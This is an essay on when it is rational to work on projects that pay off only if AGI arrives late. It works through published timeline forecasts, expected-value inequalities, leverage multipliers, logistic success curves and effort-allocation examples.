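# When it is rational to bet on long AGI timelines while believing short timelines are more likely

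## What the bet is and where forecasts stand

People make a long-timelines bet when they do work or save money in a way that is useful mainly if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives late, even though they think it will more likely arrive early. Suppose a researcher in late 2026 gives a 70% chance to AGI arriving within ten years and a 30% chance to it arriving later. She starts a project that needs the full ten years before it does any good, such as building a new academic field. By her own estimate the project will probably come too late, but she may still be choosing well if it would do enough good in the 30% of cases where it is ready in time.

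AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters use several similar thresholds, some easier to reach than others, so dates for different thresholds are not directly comparable. A person's timelines are the probabilities she assigns to possible arrival dates. Whether arrival counts as "early" or "late" depends on the plan. Arrival in 2031 is late for a two-year grant but early for a ten-year project.

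Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, called such a decision a "wager" on long timelines. In their example, someone thinks that AGI will more likely than not arrive within some number of years, but that little can be done in that time to make it go well, and so works on what would help if it came later. Saving money can be the same kind of wager, though it is only occasionally optimal in their model of how fast a funder should spend. The reasoning depends on what effort can achieve as well as on when AGI will arrive, so someone can accept that AGI is probably close and still refuse the wager because she thinks there is plenty of useful work to do in the time left. Cook and Corlouer also describe the opposite case, in which a funder who expects AGI around 2050 spends heavily now.

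Betting on long timelines differs from believing in them and from hedging, though the three can look alike from outside. A person who gives 80% to AGI arriving after 2036 may start the same ten-year project as the bettor, but she believes that AGI is far off, so her choice needs no special defence. A foundation that funds both emergency policy work and doctoral students is hedging, because it spreads its money so that some of it is useful whenever AGI arrives. The bettor concentrates on late arrival even though she thinks early arrival is more likely. News that AI progress has sped up therefore counts against the first person's forecast, but the bettor already expected fast progress. She should change her plans only if the news shrinks her 30% probability of late arrival, say to 5%, or alters her view of what the project can do.

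The bet is a choice about work or saving. Making it doesn't require claiming that AGI will come late, and doesn't justify ignoring the 70%. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related point in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He imagines a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't. Ord thinks governments should do more to hedge against early arrival. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly, and that some may have gone past hedging into betting on early arrival, though he admits that nobody can easily see the whole portfolio.

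### Why one year is a poor summary

AGI forecasts usually reach the public as a single year, and it matters which statistic that year represents. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. An 80% interval leaves out a 10% chance of earlier arrival and a 10% chance of later arrival. These figures differ for AGI because the distributions have long right tails, since AGI could arrive many decades later than most forecasters expect but only a little sooner.

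Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is among the best-known advocates of short timelines. Ord examines his forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) also published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress that many outlets misreported as a firm prediction. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

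Anyone choosing a project needs to know the probability that AGI will arrive after the project starts to be useful. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. The median falls in the next term, so a planner who prepared only for the median would be preparing for a period with a 35% probability. A ten-year project begun in late 2026 would be ready shortly before the third term ends in January 2037. On these figures, it has roughly a one in four chance of being ready in time, close to the imagined researcher's 30%.

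Ord thinks nearly everyone's distribution should be broad, partly because experts disagree. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expected systems comparable to a "country of geniuses" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord argues that anyone with a narrow range must think informed people who disagree are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly. He adds that the experts' own distributions are wide. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal.

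The argument from disagreement carries most weight for a bystander who cannot judge the evidence, and less for a forecaster who has worked through it and found the other side's reasons poor. Some of the disagreement also comes from people forecasting different things. But the long-timelines bet needs only some probability that AGI arrives late, and Kokotajlo's own forecast included that, so the bet does not depend on deferring to sceptics.

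Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. His threshold is "transformative AI", meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose it because plans that mature after that point are likely to be badly disrupted. His example is writing a book, which he estimates takes about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of coming sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. On the Kokotajlo forecast, with its median in 2030, it would keep less than half. Writing the book is therefore a bet on long timelines for someone with Kokotajlo's forecast, but not for Ord, who expects to finish in time.

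### The forecasts of late 2026

Published forecasts still differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the longest timelines of the prominent forecasts. The institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, defining AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Conditional on that, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median year for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives only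 about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, though this is rough because medians across a panel do not strictly multiply. A person with that outlook who starts a ten-year project is acting in line with her own forecast.

There are good reasons to think these dates are too late. The panel also forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and its medians were between 3 and 4 hours of human working time. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, put one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic.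 Errors over 18 months suggest the direction in which a forecast for 2050 is wrong, but not the size of the error.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have moved much further. On 6 October 2022, Cook and Corlouer recorded the community's median for AGI as 2040, with a 25% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2072. Ord reproduces a chart in which the average Metaculus forecast falls from about 50 years away to about 5 within a five-year span, although the community's distribution remains very broad. The question is an imperfect measure of AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that its definition includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities, but does not require the ability to carry out long projects or reach new scientific insights. A model could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The site's forecasters also seem unusually interested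 in AI.

The AI Futures Project is the hardest test of the bet, because its members expect AGI soonest and publish their numbers. Its milestone closest to AGI is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also tracks an earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. In the same update, Brendan Halstead judged the group's model too confident. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January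 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. His figures leave a 20% chance that the Automated Coder will not have arrived by January 2035, and at least as high a chance for AGI, which is the harder milestone.

Less than three months later the group revised its dates sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Its main reason was a METR report of 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising,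 and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this the group derived a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of its August model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

How far to follow them depends largely on evidence that outsiders cannot check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), but the company redacted the most important data as proprietary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said the size of the speed-up was hard to determine. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more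 slowly between June and October than short-timelines forecasts implied. This is a serious objection to extrapolating from test scores, which favour tidy tasks. It bears less directly on METR's estimate, because Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company that METR studied.

Recent shifts in these forecasts are also a reason to be cautious about any one of them. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) shows that individual forecasters moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later during 2025, and earlier again in early 2026. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025 and at 2028 or 2029 in the autumn of 2026. He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take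 the technology more seriously.

Even the November forecast leaves a 35–65% chance that AGI arrives in 2028 or later, which is a large chance for a plan that pays off within a year or so. But the imagined researcher needs AGI to arrive after 2036, and the chance of that is probably well below the 20–24% that Halstead's and Kokotajlo's earlier figures implied. The update's main extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028, so much of the 35–65% presumably falls in the few years after that. Her 30% was close to what a leading short-timelines forecaster believed earlier in 2026, but she would now have to defend it against him.

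Both the August and November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland and colleagues urge a slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and any chance that this happens raises the probability of late arrival. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the new forecasts move in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He rejects any plan that relies on having more time than 2027 may allow, and any plan that has no fallback if the crucial events come later.

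## The expected-value condition for the bet

The imagined researcher needs more than a forecast to decide whether to start her ten-year project. She also has to estimate how much good the project would do if AGI arrives late, and how much good she could do with the same years if it arrives early. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill call this leverage in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), meaning the impact they would expect a strategy to have if AGI arrived at a given time. Leverage leaves out how likely that time is, so someone can rate the leverage of her work under late arrival very highly and still decide against it because late arrival is too improbable.

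Cook and Corlouer combine the two quantities in their spending model. For every possible year, they multiply the probability that AGI arrives then by the probability that it goes well, given the research and influence that the funder has built up by that date. They add up the results and look for the plan with the highest total. The model assumes that spending cannot delay AGI, so the arrival probabilities are the same under every plan and only the chances of success differ. Subtracting one plan's total from another's therefore leaves, for each year, the probability of arrival times the difference that the choice of plan makes to success. An action is worth the sum, over all arrival times, of

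probability of arrival at that time × leverage at that time.

With only two cases, a project aimed at late arrival beats one aimed at early arrival when

p(late) × leverage(late) > p(early) × leverage(early),

or, after rearranging,

leverage(late) / leverage(early) > p(early) / p(late).

The left side is the ratio of the ten-year project's benefit if AGI arrives late to the emergency project's benefit if AGI arrives early, and the right side is the odds against late arrival. The researcher gives 70% to early arrival and 30% to late, so she needs a ratio above 70/30, or 2.33. Suppose her ten-year project would raise the chance that AGI goes well by 3 percentage points if it is ready in time, and her best emergency project would raise it by 1 point if AGI arrives early. The ten-year project is then worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points in expectation and the emergency project 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so she should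 take the bet.

The required ratio rises steeply as late arrival becomes less likely, from 4 at a 20% chance to 9 at 10% and 19 at 5%. A project with three times the leverage of its rival breaks even at 25%, so the researcher has only 5 percentage points to spare. If she adopted Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, which gives 24% to everything after the third presidential term, the ten-year project would be worth 0.72 points and the emergency project 0.76, so the bet would narrowly fail. If she accepts the November forecasts, which probably put late arrival well below 20%, she needs a project with more than four times the leverage of the alternative.

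Counting percentage points is enough only if success is worth the same whenever it comes. Taylor and MacAskill doubt that it is. They compared worlds in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, and each guessed how valuable the future would be in each world, provided that AI does not take over. Success is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 by Taylor's estimates, and 1.54 times as much by MacAskill's. Someone who put 70% on 2027 and 30% on 2035 would then need the later bet to add only about 1.8 or 1.5 times as many percentage points as the earlier one. This does not lower the ratio the researcher needs, because her project will not be ready until late 2036, and both sets of estimates for 2045 are at or below the 2027 level.

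Delay also reduces a project's expected value. Cook and Corlouer reduce the weight of later success by 2% a year, to allow for other catastrophes and anything else that might make the work useless in the meantime. At that rate, her 0.9 points shrink to 0.7 if the late date is about twelve and a half years after the early one. If her two cases are AGI in 2031 and AGI in 2046, the emergency project has the higher expected value.

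### Projects that help in both cases

Most real projects would have some value whether AGI arrives early or late, but the calculation so far counts each project's value in only one case. Suppose the emergency project also trains people and produces tools that stay useful, so that it adds 1 point if AGI arrives early and 0.7 points if it arrives late. Its expected value is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 points, slightly more than the ten-year project's 0.90.

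The ten-year project still does more than four times as much good under late arrival. It loses because the researcher has to compare the two projects within each case. The ten-year project is ahead by 2.3 points in the case with a 30% probability and behind by 1 point in the case with a 70% probability. Its lead is 2.3 times its deficit, slightly less than the 2.33 that the odds require. The general condition for the bet is therefore

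p(late) × lead under late arrival > p(early) × deficit under early arrival.

The simpler inequality is the special case in which neither project spills over.

Long projects can also have some value if AGI arrives early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) could be useful, because people could hand it to the AI systems that take over the research and would then depend less on those systems' own judgement about what to study. If this gave the ten-year project as little as 0.02 percentage points under early arrival, its value would rise to 0.914 and it would be ahead again. Nobody can estimate such effects that precisely, so the researcher has no good reason to trust the ranking when two options come out this close.

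### Levin's DIAL calculation

Trevor Levin applied similar reasoning to a career choice in *Timelines to what?* (2026), published on the Substack of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Someone is choosing between taking a master's degree in public policy, from January 2027 to December 2028, and going straight into an entry-level policy job. Levin assumes that the degree would make her 40% more effective from graduation until the end of 2036, and that it would make no difference after that because the rest of her CV would matter more.

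Levin starts with the method he wants to replace, which treats the end of 2033 as a deadline. By that method, the job gives seven years of work and the degree gives five years that count for 1.4 each, so the two options tie at seven. When he uses a distribution of AGI arrival dates instead, the degree comes out barely ahead.

Levin then changes the distribution to measure when the most important decisions about AI will happen, giving each period a share of "decision importance". He does this because people have probably made some of the important decisions already, and will make others after the milestones that forecasters track, such as how to use the technology once the worst dangers are past. The shares come from a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who endorsed something like 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036. This is noticeably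 later than the capability forecast that Levin draws from Greenblatt's views, which gives full automation of AI research and development a 50% chance by March 2031.

With these shares, the degree has the higher expected value. If she takes the job, she contributes during all three periods up to 2036, which together hold 60% of the importance. If she takes the degree, she misses the first period, but her work in the other two, which hold 45%, counts 1.4 times as much, equivalent to 63%. Work after 2036 counts the same either way.

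The last step adjusts for leverage, or how much good the same work does in each period. Levin assumes that it does three times as much good before 2029 as in 2029–2036, and a third as much after 2036, because fewer people are working on the problem now and it is easier to see whom and what to target. He multiplies each period's share by its leverage, rescales the products to add up to 100%, and calls the result the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

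| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | DIAL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

The job now scores higher than the degree, 87 to about 61, because she would spend the most valuable period studying if she took the degree.

Levin crudely repurposed the multipliers from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 Coefficient Giving survey, and he thinks they may well be totally wrong. This matters less for the decision about the degree because, with Greenblatt's shares, the job is the better choice whenever the multiplier for the years before 2029 exceeds 1.2. At Levin's multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double her effectiveness to match the job.

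The multipliers matter far more for a long-timelines bet. The imagined researcher's project will be ready only at the end of 2036, so it can affect only the last period. On decision importance alone, the odds against it are 60 to 40, so to break even it would have to do 1.5 times as much good as a project that helps throughout the earlier years. With Levin's leverage multipliers, the odds are 87 to 13 and it would have to do nearly seven times as much. Milder multipliers of 2 and 1/2 would lower this to just under four times. The case for or against her project therefore depends heavily on a survey answer that Levin himself doesn't trust.

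He also points out that a degree is a fairly flexible investment, which is useful if nothing decisive happens before 2029. Research aimed at a late AGI arrival is a worse investment because more people will be working on the problem by then, and the researcher has to guess at a situation that may look quite different from today's.

Decision importance, unlike the probability that AGI arrives in a given period, already includes how much is at stake in that period's decisions, so anyone who uses the method has to leave the stakes out of the leverage multiplier to avoid counting them twice. Late-maturing plans also look better under this measure than under an arrival forecast, because AGI could arrive in 2031 and still leave important decisions for 2037. That helps the researcher only if her project would still be useful after AGI arrives. A new field of experts on governing advanced AI might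 be useful then, but a field devoted to preventing accidents with the first such systems probably would not be.

### Going all in or splitting

The inequality ranks two projects, but how to divide effort between them also depends on how returns change as effort grows. Under constant returns, the thousandth hour on a project adds as much as the first, so all the effort should go to the higher-ranked project. With 0.9 for the ten-year project and 0.7 for the other, the researcher should work only on the ten-year project.

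Under diminishing returns the first hours are the most valuable, and she should shift effort to the other project until the last hour adds the same amount to both. Logarithmic returns, where every doubling of effort brings the same gain, are a convenient case. If *x* is the share that goes to early arrival, the total is

0.7 × log(*x*) + 0.9 × log(1 − *x*),

which is highest when 0.7/*x* = 0.9/(1 − *x*). Solving this gives *x* = 0.7/1.6, or about 44%. Each option gets a share in proportion to its weight, so the weaker one still receives almost half of the effort.

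Other curves with diminishing returns give similar answers. Cook and Corlouer guess that a funder who doubles yearly spending on safety research makes the stock of research grow 1.23 times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.3 on spending. If the chance of success followed the same curve, 41% of the effort would go to early arrival. Their 90% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.1 to 0.6, and the share falls only from 43% to 35% over that range. The split becomes lopsided when returns are almost constant, with early arrival getting about 7% at an exponent of 0.9.

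However, the chance of success may not follow such a curve. Cook and Corlouer's own success curve is S-shaped. On its lower part, extra effort brings increasing returns, so half-finishing two projects can be worse than finishing one.

An individual and a large funder with identical beliefs can therefore be right to act differently. One person's hours hardly affect how crowded a line of work is, and many long projects are worth little when half done, so an individual should usually choose either short-timeline or long-timeline work. A foundation that spends enough to exhaust the best opportunities of one kind should fund the other kind as well.

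In Cook and Corlouer's model, such a mixed portfolio is worth having because of diminishing returns, although people often describe it as the cautious choice. The model has only two outcomes, AGI going well or not, so a funder can do no better than to maximise the probability of the good outcome, whatever her attitude to risk. If returns were constant, hedging would only lower that probability.

### What others do, and who is choosing

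Returns diminish as more people work on the same scenario, so one person's best choice depends on what others have chosen. Suppose 100 people share the researcher's estimates and returns are logarithmic. The best division is 44 people on early arrival and 56 on late. If 70 already work on early arrival and 30 on late, the next person adds about 0.7/70 = 0.010 by joining the early group and 0.9/30 = 0.030 by joining the late group, so she should work on late arrival. If the group sizes are reversed, she adds about 0.7/30 = 0.023 by joining the early group and 0.9/70 = 0.013 by joining the late group, so she should work on early arrival, even though her forecast and her view of leverage haven't changed.

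People disagree about how much weight to give crowding. In March 2025, in *tlevin's Quick takes*, Levin objected to the common rule of preferring neglected problems. He preferred to look at existing projects and ask whether one could improve on them or make the people already working on them more effective. That others work on something is also some evidence that the work is feasible. Michael Dickens replied that he still thought neglectedness was a strong heuristic.

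Levin's advice makes sense for someone who can inspect the projects, because a headcount is only a rough guide to how much the next person would add. It is harder to follow when comparing all the work aimed at early arrival with all the work aimed at late arrival, since hardly anyone can inspect that much. His own 2026 multipliers rest partly on neglectedness, so if they are right today, they should shrink as more people move into work on early arrival.

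Leverage also differs from person to person. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, thinks people at leading AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on the forecast. The inequality explains why. An official who could add 1 point under early arrival and 1.5 under late has a ratio of 1.5, too low for the bet at 70/30. A student who could add 0.1 points under early arrival and 1 under late has a ratio of 10, which is enough even if she gives late arrival only a 10% chance. The bet can be right for the student even though she would add less than the official in both cases.

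Taylor and MacAskill, at Forethought, reach a similar division of labour. For work on preventing an AI takeover, they find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once have more leverage if AI research is automated by 2027, while funders have more if it happens closer to 2035. They tentatively suggest that people who want to improve the future in other ways focus on 2045. But they deliberately set aside how likely each date is, and a full recommendation also needs those probabilities. A funder who accepts their view of leverage but gives 2035 a small enough probability should still fund work aimed at early automation.

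### Is the field hedging or betting?

Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk already bet on early arrival, while Levin doubts that the AI safety field's allocation is especially far off from his leverage-weighted shares. Both could be describing the same allocation, though they seem to disagree. If the field puts 44% of its effort into the years before 2029, that is about three times those years' 15% share of decision importance. Someone who accepts Levin's threefold multiplier would consider this reasonable, even though it would be a heavy bet on early arrival if work did equal good in every period.

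Levin's comparison also treats DIAL shares as shares of effort, which is correct if returns are logarithmic. If returns are constant, the whole field should work on the years before 2029, and if they diminish faster than logarithmically, effort should be divided more evenly than in his comparison. The 44% here matches the figure in the two-project example by coincidence.

No one seems to have measured how the community divides its effort between timelines. Levin offers only an impression, and Delaney suggests that an analysis would be interesting. But a count alone would not settle the disagreement, because the value of one more person also depends on the leverage in each period. If the field matched the DIAL shares exactly, one more person would do equal good in any period, given Levin's multipliers and logarithmic returns. With that same division but equal leverage in every period, one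 more person preparing for the years after 2036 would do nine times as much good as one more preparing for the years before 2029.

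## How the chance of success responds to extra effort

The leverage figures used so far, from the researcher's 3 points against 1 to Levin's multipliers, were guesses. People who bet on long timelines often base their leverage estimates on the belief that success is nearly hopeless if AGI arrives early, so extra effort would change almost nothing. If it arrives late, they think success is still possible and effort could make it more likely. The success curve in Cook and Corlouer's model provides a way to quantify this reasoning.

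The curve relates preparedness, the research and influence that people have accumulated by the time AGI arrives, to the probability that AGI goes well:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

The probability of success, Q, is a logistic function of preparedness, S. The difficulty of the problem, S₀, is the level of preparedness at which success and failure are equally likely. The positive number l sets how steep the curve is. Cook and Corlouer let users choose l and S₀ based on their own beliefs about how hard it is to make AGI safe, and nobody has the data to measure either.

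Rewriting the formula in terms of odds gives Q/(1 − Q) = e^(l(S − S₀)), so each extra unit of preparedness multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, wherever one starts. But the gain in percentage points depends heavily on the starting point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, illustrated this in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). In his dialogue, a start-up is building trading drones under a boss who doesn't take security seriously. A tactful adviser might quintuple the project's odds, from a million to one against to 200,000 to one against, and its chance of success would still round to 0.0%. The same fivefold improvement would take a project from 15% to 47%, a gain about 80,000 times as large.

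Differentiating Q gives the benefit of a little more preparedness. Write u for e^(−l(S − S₀)), so that Q = 1/(1 + u) and 1 − Q = u/(1 + u). Then

dQ/dS = l·u/(1 + u)² = l·Q(1 − Q).

The gain is largest at Q = 50%, where it is 0.25*l*. It falls to 0.0099*l* at both Q = 1%, where so much is missing that a little more preparedness rarely makes the difference, and Q = 99%, where AGI will almost certainly go well anyway. Cook and Corlouer encounter this small gain at high Q when they discuss research by people outside the funder's control. If others do a great deal of research, the funder's own spending hardly matters. Their model handles outside research poorly, and they expect this to be its biggest weakness for anyone with long timelines.

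Q has to include all the work other people will have done by the time AGI arrives. Someone may think AGI would have a 1% chance of going well if it arrived tomorrow, but that five years of other people's work will raise this to 10%. For arrival in five years, she should use the slope at 10%, which is nine times the slope at 1%.

### When early arrival looks hopeless

Suppose the researcher thinks AGI has a 1% chance of going well if it arrives early and a 20% chance if it arrives late. Assume for now that the curve's steepness, l, the preparedness a given effort produces, and the value of success are the same in both cases. The slopes are then 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, each multiplied by l, so a little effort does about 16 times as much good under late arrival. Effort that raises the odds of success by a tenth adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success under early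 arrival and 1.6 under late arrival.

With a leverage ratio of 16, the bet breaks even when the probability of late arrival is 1/17, or about 6%. The researcher's 30% is far above that, and the bet could still be worth making even under the November forecasts.

Now suppose the chances of success are 20% under early arrival and 80% under late arrival. Most of that difference doesn't depend on her effort. The slope is 0.16*l* in both cases, so extra effort does equal good in each, and she should work on the likelier one.

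| Success if early | Success if late | Leverage of late relative to early | Break-even chance of late arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 16 | 6% |
| 5% | 20% | 3.4 | 23% |
| 20% | 50% | 1.6 | 39% |
| 20% | 80% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 0.64 | 61% |
| 80% | 99% | 0.06 | 94% |

Only the top two rows support a bet by someone who gives late arrival 30%. In fact, how hopeful she is about late arrival matters less than whether she is very pessimistic about early arrival. The slope never exceeds 0.25*l*, and at 30% she needs a ratio of 2.33, so the slope under early arrival must be below 0.107*l*. That rules out any chance of early success between about 12% and 88%. If she gives late arrival only 10%, she has to put early success below about 3%. (A chance above 97% would also make the slope small enough, but few people who worry about AI risk are that confident.)

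These limits depend on the curve being equally steep in both cases. If it were half as steep under late arrival, the ratio in the first row would fall from 16 to 8 and the break-even probability would rise to 11%. The limits also apply only to small additions of effort. A funder rich enough to move the chance of success out of the flat tail also has to consider the steeper part of the curve.

### How sure she has to be

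The researcher's 1% estimate depends on a view of the problem that could be wrong, for instance that nobody can make today's AI systems safe in a few years. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the problem is easier and that the chance of success under early arrival is really 50%. The slope is then 0.0099*l* with 90% probability and 0.25*l* with 10% probability, which averages to 0.034*l*. Late arrival's advantage drops from a factor of 16 to about 4.7, so the bet now requires a 17.5% chance of late arrival instead of 6%.

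Almost three-quarters of the value of early effort now comes from the 10% chance that she is wrong. It hardly matters if early success is even less likely than she thinks, because a slope that is nearly zero cannot fall much further. If she keeps the 10% chance of 50% and splits the other 90% equally between 1% and practically zero, the ratio recovers only to 5.4. The belief that early success is nearly hopeless is therefore a fragile reason for the bet. If she gives late arrival a 30% chance, the bet fails once the chance that early success is really at 50% exceeds about 24%. That limit falls to about 13% if she gives late arrival a 20% chance, and to only about 3% if she gives it 10%.

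However, uncertainty does not always favour early arrival. The objection works because it raises her overall chance of early success from 1% to 5.9%. If her 1% already averaged over the ways she could be wrong, it would be inconsistent with a 10% chance that the true figure is 50%, which alone would contribute 5 percentage points. For a given average *m*, the expected slope is *l* times [*m*(1 − *m*) − the variance of Q], so wider uncertainty around the same average makes effort less valuable. She therefore needs to know whether her 1% assumes that she understands the problem correctly, because if it does, it is too low to use in the calculation.

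The same applies to the 20% under late arrival. She may see a one in five chance that the problem turns out to be easy and other people solve it, which makes success 96% likely, and otherwise put success at 1%. The average is still 20%, but both possibilities lie on flat parts of the curve, so the expected slope is only about 0.016*l*. Late arrival then has 1.6 times the leverage of early arrival instead of 16 times, and with a 30% chance of late arrival she should not take the bet. The figure of 16 applies only if she believes that success under late arrival would be in doubt and that additional work could change the outcome.

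### When nobody knows the difficulty

In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what to expect from work on a one-off problem, such as a research question or a political change, when we don't know its difficulty even to within a factor of ten. In his model, work achieves nothing until the resources spent reach some threshold, D, at which point the problem is solved. Because we don't know D, our expected chance of success rises gradually as resources grow, rather than jumping at a single point.

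He proposes treating every order of magnitude in the plausible range as equally likely to contain D. If the range runs from *x* to *y*, the chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is

log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*).

Returns are therefore logarithmic, and one more unit of effort adds 1/(*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)) to the chance of success, which shrinks as *z* grows. Suppose that making AGI safe takes somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and that people will have put in 1,000 by an early arrival or 10,000 by a late one. The chance of success is then 25% under early arrival and 50% under late arrival. Ten more researcher-years add 0.11 percentage points under early arrival but only a tenth as much, 0.011 points, under late arrival, because they increase the larger total by a smaller proportion.

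This reverses the result of the first example because it drops the assumption that the same effort produces the same preparedness in both cases. The researcher could still be right, because her 1% puts early arrival at the lower edge of the plausible range, where Cotton-Barratt's approximation breaks down. But she needs a reason for putting the edge there. Cotton-Barratt gives one that would be sufficient. If part of the task requires a known minimum amount of effort, there is no chance of success below that minimum, however uncertain the rest may be. A claim that some necessary step takes at least ten years, however much anyone spends, would therefore support the bet much better than a general feeling that the problem is very hard. The claim would support the bet only if AGI cannot go well without that step.

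### Playing to your outs

In card games such as Magic: The Gathering, a player who is far behind may do best to stop limiting her losses and plan for the few draws, called "outs", that would let her win. Jeffrey Ladish applied this strategy to AI risk in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). Delaney connects it with timelines, since someone who thinks catastrophe very likely might expect that if humanity survives, AGI will probably have come late, and so might do more good by focusing on cases where it does.

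Using the researcher's figures, the chance that AGI arrives early and goes well is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.7%, and the chance that it arrives late and goes well is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. Late arrival accounts for about 90% of the total chance that AGI goes well, although it has only a 30% chance of happening.

An optimist can use a similar argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving early, with a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, and a 70% chance of arriving late, with a 1% chance of catastrophe. Early arrival then accounts for 6 of the 6.7 percentage points of total risk. If she wants to prevent a catastrophe, she should bet on short timelines and prepare for early arrival, even though she expects AGI to come late.

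The optimist's assumption that early arrival is more dangerous has some support. Taylor and MacAskill, at Forethought, think it quite likely that the risk of an AI takeover is lower on longer timelines. People would have had more time to work on the problem, and AI would probably improve more slowly once it automates AI research, so developers could use weaker systems they trust to monitor and help train the stronger ones. They see one good reason to think otherwise: today's systems learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to align. They also point out that if the risk is lower, there is less of it to reduce.

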